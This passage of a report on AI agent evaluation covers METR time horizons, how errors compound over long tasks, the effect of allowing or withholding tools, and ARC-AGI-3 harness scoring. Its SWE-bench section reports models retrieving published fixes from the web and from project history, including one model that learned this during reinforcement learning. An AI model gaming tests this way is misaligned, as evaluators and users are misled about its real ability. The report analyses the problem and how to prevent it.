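| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 5 h | About 4 h |

The prediction is far off for Opus 4.5 and fairly close for Mythos Preview. METR had few long tasks when it tested Opus 4.5, and its upper limit for that model's 50% horizon was over 20 hours, so the mismatch might be partly noise.

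Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts that the failure rate probably falls with length. The evidence is a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton, who added a parameter, κ, to the curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, the failure rate is constant, and with a lower κ it declines. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator built on this work, gives values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, with no relation between κ and model size. The lower end of the range for models changes the predictions considerably:

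| Length of task | Success if κ = 1 | Success if κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

A declining failure rate predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones than a constant rate does. The curve compares different tasks and does not track when an attempt goes wrong, so it doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. A mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model fails 1% of steps on half of the tasks and 0.1% on the other half. It completes 64% of all 100-step tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to that result would predict about 1% success at 1,000 steps, but the true figure is 18%, because the model still completes many of the easier tasks.

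Data from inside OpenAI fit this explanation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If failure depended only on length and occurred at a constant rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%. The kind of work made a bigger difference than length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

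### Adding steps without adding difficulty

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, which combines the number of steps with their difficulty. An hour of renaming files and an hour of hunting for one subtle bug count the same, though only the renaming has many steps, the n in p^n. METR's tasks therefore can't show whether the number of steps alone causes failures. Testing that requires adding steps of the same kind.

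Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that small models can do each step. The model receives a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each word in a list of five-letter words. At every turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply the plan (which word comes next) and all the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

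The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the smaller ones already had all the information they needed.

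Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the main assumption behind p^n. The cause might have been the growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Using a larger model did not fix it. The effect also depends on the task. When Li and colleagues blanked out the models' earlier replies in ordinary conversations, scores rose by less than 3 points on average.

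Letting models reason before answering removed self-conditioning in the models tested and greatly increased the number of additions they could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 3,000 steps. These results can't be compared directly with Qwen3-32B's 15, because in that test the model got one word per turn.

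The addition task results are the clearest evidence for the short-horizon explanation, but they apply mainly to models that answer without thinking. For those models, near-perfect accuracy on one step was a poor predictor of accuracy on the fiftieth. The task also leaves out most of what makes long work hard for a person, such as deciding what to do next, and it offers few chances to correct mistakes, because a wrong total looks no different from a right one. Failures on other long tasks can have simpler causes, such as a puzzle solution that exceeds the model's output limit.

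### How the agent sees its progress

A longer task also puts more intermediate results on the screen. After 12 steps, an agent has to pick out the one it needs from a dozen. Nie, Lan and colleagues varied how these results appeared while keeping the task the same (*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, October 2026).

The tasks consist of 4, 8 or 16 simple operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering. At each step, the agent sees two possible operations with all the details filled in, and must choose the right one and write the tool call. The software rejects a wrong call, shows an error and lets the agent try again, up to twice the number of steps. In the full view, the agent sees the contents of every table made so far. In the compact view, it sees every table's name but only the contents of those that the correct next operation uses.

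After training on 4-step tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, completed 20 of 20 of them in the full view, but only 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none with 16. These results seemed to clearly support a short-horizon explanation before the researchers switched the same model to the compact view.

| Model | 16-step tasks completed, full view | 16-step tasks completed, compact view |
| --- | --- | --- |
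| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 4-step tasks | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training on these tasks | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no training on these tasks | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

So the number of steps can't explain most of the failures, and a second test supports this. The researchers put the smallest model into the middle of a 16-step task and asked only for the next action. Every earlier step had been done correctly, so accumulated errors couldn't cause a wrong choice. From the fifth step on, the model chose correctly 98% of the time in the compact view but only 50% of the time in the full view, which is no better than chance with two options.

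The compact view also hints at the right operation, since the tables it shows are the ones that operation needs. To check how much this hint matters, Nie and colleagues named the relevant tables in both views. The smallest model then completed 7 of 20 tasks in the full view and 19 of 20 in the compact one, so the hint explains only part of the gap. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main problem either. In one control, adding eight irrelevant tables made the prompt more than four times as long and hardly changed the results, though other amounts of padding had less regular effects.

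Familiarity with the view mattered even when the model had practised on full-length tasks. The researchers trained the smallest model on 16-step tasks, three times in each view. All three versions trained in the compact view completed 50 of 50 new tasks in that view and none in the full view. The three trained in the full view completed 35 to 49 tasks in that view and 24 to 50 in the compact view. With one pair of 8B models, training in the full view carried over perfectly to the compact view, but training in the compact view again led to no successes in the full view. An evaluator who changed the task length and the view together could easily mistake the effect of an unfamiliar view for a limit on the length of task the model can complete.

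In the full view, the 27B model completed 80% of the 16-step tasks because it could correct its mistakes. Its choices from the fifth step on were right 82% of the time. If one wrong call had ended the task, it could have completed at most about 9% of these tasks. Every run included at least one rejected call, and the average run took 23 calls. The software made mistakes easy to correct by catching every one before it did any damage, which an email program or a live database would not do.

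The results may not carry over to other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, training the 27B model in a compact view improved its choice of next action in both views. Accuracy per step also may not predict success on long tasks. In ScienceWorld, a version of the model trained on short and long tasks chose the reference action 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a version trained only on short ones, but it completed 27 of 90 tasks while the other completed 46.

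### Rising horizons and messier work

A 27-hour horizon rules out the claim that leading models succeed only on tasks with a few steps. The short-horizon explanation has weakened with every new generation of models, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. But the tasks used to measure the horizon share some other favorable conditions, and the 50% success rate that defines it is low for many uses.

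Marcus objects that someone who needs 99% success can rely on the model only for much shorter tasks. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. With κ = 0.6, it would be less than two minutes. These figures extrapolate the curves far beyond what a few hundred tasks can test, but the difference between them shows that one can infer very little about reliability from the 50% horizon.

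Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic that we can learn hardly anything from the graph. He quotes a list of differences that METR's own researchers published in 2025. A program had to be able to score every task, which favors tasks with clear goals. The tasks involved no other agents, few of them required saving a scarce resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. The last difference is directly relevant to p^n, because an agent that can try again does not need a low error rate at every step.

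Automatic scoring can also count work as finished when people would not. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The rejected changes may still be useful drafts, but the human time for the task should then include finishing them.

Naam compares benchmark horizons with data from real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Even the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap,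 which unclear requests or missing context could explain. His benchmark figures are also extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly on the same models.

OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement, though with lower success rates. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate doubled from 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The conditions that hold agents back in real research therefore don't seem to be fixed limits, though OpenAI's estimates cover only its own staff's work.

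The largest gap in the evidence is still tasks without a checkable answer, though the November update included a few. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. Scoring an argument needn't take long, so a short horizon can't fully explain that result. Multi-week office projects are long, and their quality is also hard to judge. To separate the effect of length from the effect of needing judgment, an evaluator would need experts to grade short and long versions of tasks that call for judgment.

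## How scores change when tools are withheld or allowed

Long tasks usually involve tools, because a model can't run a program or look up a train time without them. Withholding tools can make a model look better or worse than it would be in practice, and allowing them can reveal the answer.

### The steps of a tool call

In one problem from a November 2026 benchmark, a user asks when the next "big game" is without naming a sport or a team. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, give the agent 48 functions for this problem, from a basketball data service, a web search service and a geographic database. Once the agent has found out that the user means the Los Angeles Lakers in October, it might proceed like this:

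1. Choose a tool. The harness lists the tools in the prompt, and the model picks the basketball data over the web search.
2. Form the request. The model writes the tool's name and details such as the team and month in a fixed format. The harness reads this text and runs the tool.
3. Read the result. The harness adds the output to the prompt, and the model has to find the right game in it.
4. Decide what to do next. The model can answer, call another tool or ask the user a question.

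Each step of using a tool can go wrong, and more reasoning doesn't always help. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that worked through a calculation in its written reasoning, never called the code tool and gave a confident wrong answer. It used the tool correctly when reasoning was turned off. In another case, the model concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. *The Reasoning Trap* found that training models to reason better also increased invalid tool calls when no suitable tool was available, even if the training used only tasks without tools, such as mathematics.

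A test without tools can't reveal errors in using them, so it can overstate how well a model would do in a job that requires tools. It can also understate a model's ability if a calculator or a short program would have solved the problem. A test with tools can overstate ability if one of the tools supplies the answer.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument about understated ability concerns a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move all but the largest out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

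2^n − 1

moves. That is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to solve puzzles by writing out every move without tools. The models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Near that point they started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models lacked problem-solving skills that generalize to harder puzzles.

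Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes some 328,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Twelve is the largest number of disks whose solution would fit within that limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

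The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut long answers short by choice, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten disks. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list would have been correct.

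Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, directly tested whether long outputs explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so answer length was not the whole problem. The comparison is imperfect because continuing from the middle of a puzzle may be harder than reciting a solution from the beginning.

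A constant error rate per move can also produce a sudden collapse, without a sudden loss of understanding. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is what an error rate of about 0.7% per move would produce. The same rate would give 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine.

### Impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen's other objection, that the original test included unsolvable puzzles and counted them as failures, was plainly right. In this second puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs. They point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

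When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. So the number of moves did not predict difficulty well, probably because a larger boat allows the same simple pattern to repeat.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk Hanoi solution. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models a Python interpreter or a scratchpad for the Apple puzzles. With these tools, reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan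 (2025) similarly argue that the original collapse reflected the limits of a text-only test.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning. They say a program would reveal little about it because the standard solutions are probably in the training data. They compare critics to a student who complains about having to solve integrals by hand when software could do it.

That is a fair defense of withholding tools, but withholding them also limits what the results can show. The Apple experiment established that several 2025 models could not reliably carry out a few hundred exact steps without tools, even with instructions. Its critics established that some of the test items were impossible and that the scores were a poor measure of what a model could do with a computer. Since the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise, writing it is weak evidence that a model could devise an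 algorithm for an unfamiliar puzzle. A better test would require models to write programs that solve newly invented puzzles.

Neither side showed a permanent limit on reasoning without tools, and GPT-5 later managed over 2,100 additions in a row. *The Deterministic Horizon*, however, reports that leading models lose accuracy on exact tasks beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps and should then hand the work to a tool. The results may differ because a running total is one number, while a puzzle position can involve many pieces that the model has to track.

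Tools may help less as models get better at reasoning. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares answering a logic puzzle directly with making moves one by one and checking the board for broken rules. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles directly and 33.3% of the same puzzles with board checks, a gain of four puzzles. Models with weaker reasoning gained up to 30 points, though most of the tests with board checks used 30 puzzles. The checks also reveal mistakes, so part of the gain comes from extra information.

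### New tools without practice

Access to a tool helps only if the model can use it. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 tools for questions about maps and cluttered images. Some read text or located objects, while others cropped the image or drew a path on it. GPT-5 did better with the tools. Qwen3-VL models often did worse, although the drop was smaller for larger models.

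The researchers examined 300 questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly with tools. The Qwen model with 8 billion parameters failed on 166 of them. In 59% of these failures it had skipped a tool it needed, and in 31% a tool's output had misled it. The largest Qwen model failed on 133, but tool output misled it in 61% of those cases, or about 81 questions, compared with about 51 for the smaller model. Badly formatted calls explained almost none of the failures. Using tools better therefore requires some skepticism about what they return. Because the sample includes only questions that GPT-5 answered correctly with tools, it can't show how often tools hurt GPT-5.

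Li, Lu and colleagues next trained the 8B model to use the tools, first on examples generated with GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning.

| Version of the 8B model | Six benchmarks similar to the training tasks | Seven other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, no tools | 44.1% | 31.7% |
| Trained and tested without tools | 40.9% | 34.7% |
| Trained and tested with tools | 54.1% | 36.1% |

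On the six familiar benchmarks, the model trained with tools scored 13 points higher than the one trained without them. When the researchers removed its tools for the test, its score fell to 44.4%, almost the same as before training, so a test without tools would have shown very little of what it had learned.

On the other seven benchmarks, the advantage over training without tools was only 1.4 points. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how to use these tools on these kinds of task. It also performed poorly when some of the tools were missing. Without the tools for reading text and finding objects, it averaged 43.5%, slightly less than with no tools at all. On one set of subway-map questions, it scored 46.0% with the incomplete set of tools and 67.6% with no tools.

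### Choosing among tools when the request is incomplete

The Lakers question is one of 2,620 problems in ToolTurns, which draws on 1,827 tools. Each problem starts with an incomplete request and continues with two follow-ups from a simulated user, who supplies missing details if the agent asks. The agent chooses from a median of 15 functions.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but all three requests in 39.8% of conversations. If successes were independent, it would have resolved all three in about 34%, so some conversations were probably easier than others. All nine models scored higher on the first request than on either follow-up. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first, 65.4% on the second and 68.6% on the third.

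Efficient tool use was a poor guide to whether an agent resolved the user's request. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls and had the highest overall score for conversation quality, but it resolved only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate.

The grading makes these figures less certain. A language model judged success, and its agreement with people was substantial but imperfect (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was given only the tool results for the current request, so it could penalize an agent for correctly reusing an earlier result. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop on follow-ups this explains. The tool results came from stored responses or from another language model, so the study doesn't test how agents handle live services.

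ToolTurns shows that models with high scores on closed-book tests still have trouble when they must ask questions and choose tools. It does not measure how much trouble each causes. An evaluator could separate them by running the same problems with all the necessary information in the request. If the score rose sharply, asking questions was the main difficulty. If it barely changed, the model was probably failing to choose tools, call them or read their results.

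### When a tool supplies the answer

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report by the coding software company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the model lost internet access. Geeky Gadgets reported this in 2026 as a 14% fall, but the drop was 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score.

Cursor blocked the internet, except for downloads of standard software packages, and also removed the history of code changes that normally comes with a software project. In these tests, that history extended past the bug report and included the fix. The 14.1 points are the combined effect of both restrictions.

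Cursor had another model read all 731 original attempts without telling it which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus 4.8 had found the published fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it had searched the project's history for the fix. In 63% of the successful attempts, it had retrieved the fix.

Opus 4.8 may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it looked up the fix. It passed about 637 tasks and looked up the fix on 63% of them, or roughly 400, but it passed only about 103 fewer under the restrictions. If all the losses came from those 400 tasks, it could still solve around three-quarters of them. Some of those solutions may have come from memory of its training data, which the restrictions don't prevent.

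The restrictions could also have taken away legitimate help, such as online documentation. For Claude Opus 4.6, though, the score fell by less than a point, so losing such help can't have mattered much to that model. These are some of Cursor's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test with projects in several programming languages:

| Model, at its highest listed setting | Standard access | Restricted access |
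| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with standard access but by only six with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depended on access to the web and the project history. Opus 4.6 also moves from last place to third when access is restricted. The GPT models' drops of three or four points are harder to interpret, because unchanged reruns on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as six points.

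The size of the effect also depends on the instructions. Agents looked for an existing fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. One agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the test computer already had the repaired program, so it concluded that someone had solved the problem and looked for the solution. A human programmer might well do the same at work, where finding an existing fix saves time. It is a problem only if someone cites the score as evidence that the model can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

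Training can encourage the same behavior. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a coding model whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped to about 64% over a weekend of reinforcement learning. Poolside became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and found that the agent had been taking solutions from the project history.

To prevent this, the evaluator has to block network access rather than just remove the web search tool. CAIS notes that some harnesses give the agent an unrestricted command line, which it can use to download pages directly.

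### Tools designed around the test

A tool can also perform much of a task without containing the answer. In *AnyAct*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 122 tools for seven office, media and programming applications and tested an agent on 198 tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark of computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3% with these tools and the AnyAct harness, compared with 62.1% when it could only operate the screen, with the same limit of 50 steps.

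Some of the tools closely match tasks in the test. One task asks for the annual percentage changes in three kinds of assets, and the spreadsheet tools include `calculate_annual_asset_changes`. Another tool, `calculate_employee_ages`, turns a column of birthdays into ages. Eleven of the 30 additional tasks the agent solved were in the spreadsheet program.

Xu and colleagues warn that they developed the tools after the tasks were public, so knowledge of the test may have influenced the design. They have not tested the agent on new kinds of task with the tools frozen, or removed the tools that match particular tasks. The gain may not depend on those tools, since in the researchers' example the agent solved the asset task with general tools, creating a sheet and writing the formulas itself. But until someone runs the test without the specialized tools, the 15-point gain is weak evidence of how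 much general tools would help on other office work.

### An experiment with familiar and new tools

An evaluator could separate several of these effects by giving a model the same questions with no tools, familiar tools and new tools. Suppose there are 500 new questions about a table of invented customer orders, and every prompt includes the table. The familiar tools are Python and a standard database language. The new tools perform the same operations but have invented names and formats, and they come with full instructions. The scores below are also invented.

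| No tools | Familiar tools | New tools | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The model doesn't need tools for these questions, and having them does no harm |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | The test without tools understates what the model can do with a computer, and the model can learn a tool from instructions |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | The benefit depends on experience with particular tools |
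| 50% | 90% | 30% | The model also misuses unfamiliar tools, when it would do better to ignore them |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | Tools distract or mislead the model, so the score without them overstates how it would do with them |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The model can't use either set, or calculation isn't what makes the questions hard |

The effect of familiarity is the gain from familiar tools minus the gain from new ones. The score without tools cancels out:

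(familiar − none) − (new − none) = familiar − new

The evaluator can therefore measure it with a single paired comparison, and errors in the score without tools don't affect it.

If the new tools don't help, a script can make the correct calls and put the results in the prompt. A higher score would mean the model had trouble choosing or calling the tools, while an unchanged score would point to trouble using the results. Letting the model practice with the new tools on unrelated tables would show whether the problem is only inexperience.

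In these versions the model can still avoid the tools by reading the table. A further version would remove the table from the prompt, so the model has to fetch each order. If the score then drops, the original test overstated how well the model would do in an office where it has to look things up.

The evaluator should have different people build the tools and write the questions, and should finish the tools first, so that no tool is made to fit a question. Blocking the network and reading a sample of the transcripts would help catch answers that the model looked up. Running a simple script with no language model would show how much the tools do by themselves.

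## ARC-AGI-3, a test that changes several conditions at once

ARC-AGI-3 changes several conditions at once, so a high score on it counts against several narrow explanations. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the benchmark in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games without instructions.

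### A game from the player's side

The foundation describes the format in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions, which can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the actions do or what counts as winning.

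One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to find that out. A first key press might shift a few cells, which suggests that those cells are a character. Further moves might reveal walls, an exit and the danger of meeting a guard. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 completed all nine levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

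| Condition | In ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar interface | Mostly changed: the player has to discover the controls, though models still receive grids as text, as in the older puzzles |
| Training overlap | Reduced: the scored games are private, but 25 sample games are public |
| Static input | Changed: rules and goals emerge only through play, though the game waits for the player's next action |
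| Short horizon | Changed in number of steps: a game has at least six levels and can take hundreds of actions, but people who succeed need a median of only eight minutes |
| Absence of tool use | Kept: official runs normally provide no code execution or web search |

ARC-AGI-3 is also scored differently from ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but that gap can't show whether the model had trouble exploring, remembering what it had learned or playing efficiently.

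### Scoring by the number of actions

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the score is (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that needs 20 actions earns 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level earns zero. Squaring the ratio penalizes models that try everything until something works.

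At launch, the cap was 1 and the baseline was the second-best human player. In April 2026 the foundation raised the cap to 1.15 and changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. To save money, official runs stop after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level earns at least 4% and the 100-action example can't occur.

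Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights are 1 to 6, so the first level contributes only 1/21 of the score. A model that completed just the first level of every such game, with twice the human number of actions, would score 1.2%. A total below 1% therefore suggests little progress beyond the opening levels.

A score of 100% is well above the average person's. The foundation's claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed each one. Its table for the 25 public games shows 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scores 48%, whereas Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

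### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Every model scored below 1% in March, and GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% in the spring. The next table shows later progress on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for commercial models. The last three scores in the Standard column come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from the foundation's reports and ARC Prize's *Results*.

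| Model | Release or test | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's results page doesn't label the harness, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% is almost certainly an adapter score, since its Standard score is so much lower.

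News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison itself. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

The choice of harness also affects which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter. The foundation uses a single run for each score, so the 2-point gap could easily be random variation between runs.

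### What each harness preserves between actions

ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a "minimal, provider-neutral interface" that lets a model choose which notes to keep throughout a game. A model might note, for example, which key rotates an object and what to try next. But the private reasoning behind a move is gone by the next move unless the model put it in its notes.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests in a form the foundation can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so the model can build on its earlier work.

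ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Each of these comparisons used the same model, games and effort setting, so they are the closest thing to a paired test in the ARC-AGI-3 results. They can't separate the effect of retaining reasoning from that of compacting the conversation, because the adapter does both.

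With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. That could be noise in a single run. It may also be that a model with private reasoning turned off works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which this harness can preserve.

The adapter runs were also cheaper, probably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected models to need more exploration than people even once the models could solve the games. But the action count excludes thinking, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers' basic fee was about $13 per attempt.

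### Should a general system need help?

The foundation argues for a minimal harness because ordinary people can solve these games at its test center without a briefing or special software, and it thinks a general AI system should be able to do the same. A common interface also makes models from different companies easier to compare.

OpenAI replied in July that the official harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, 42 grids would nearly reach that limit. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, and its own products preserve it.

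When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus score is for the private games. Sol scored higher on the public games than on the private ones. The foundation's technical report describes the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

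In his response, as The Decoder reports it, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable when the settings and costs are clear. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

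OpenAI has the better argument about retained reasoning. The human testers had no notebook or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Retaining a model's reasoning gives it something similar without giving it any information about the game. The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, because the Standard score also depends on how well Astra writes notes for itself, which is closer to interface competence than to task competence. The Standard score is still useful for predicting how a model would do in software that doesn't preserve its reasoning.

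### Harnesses built for the games

The foundation's best-known evidence against specialized harnesses comes from a team at Duke University. Their harness let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves and grids. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. In BP35, it scored 0% either way.

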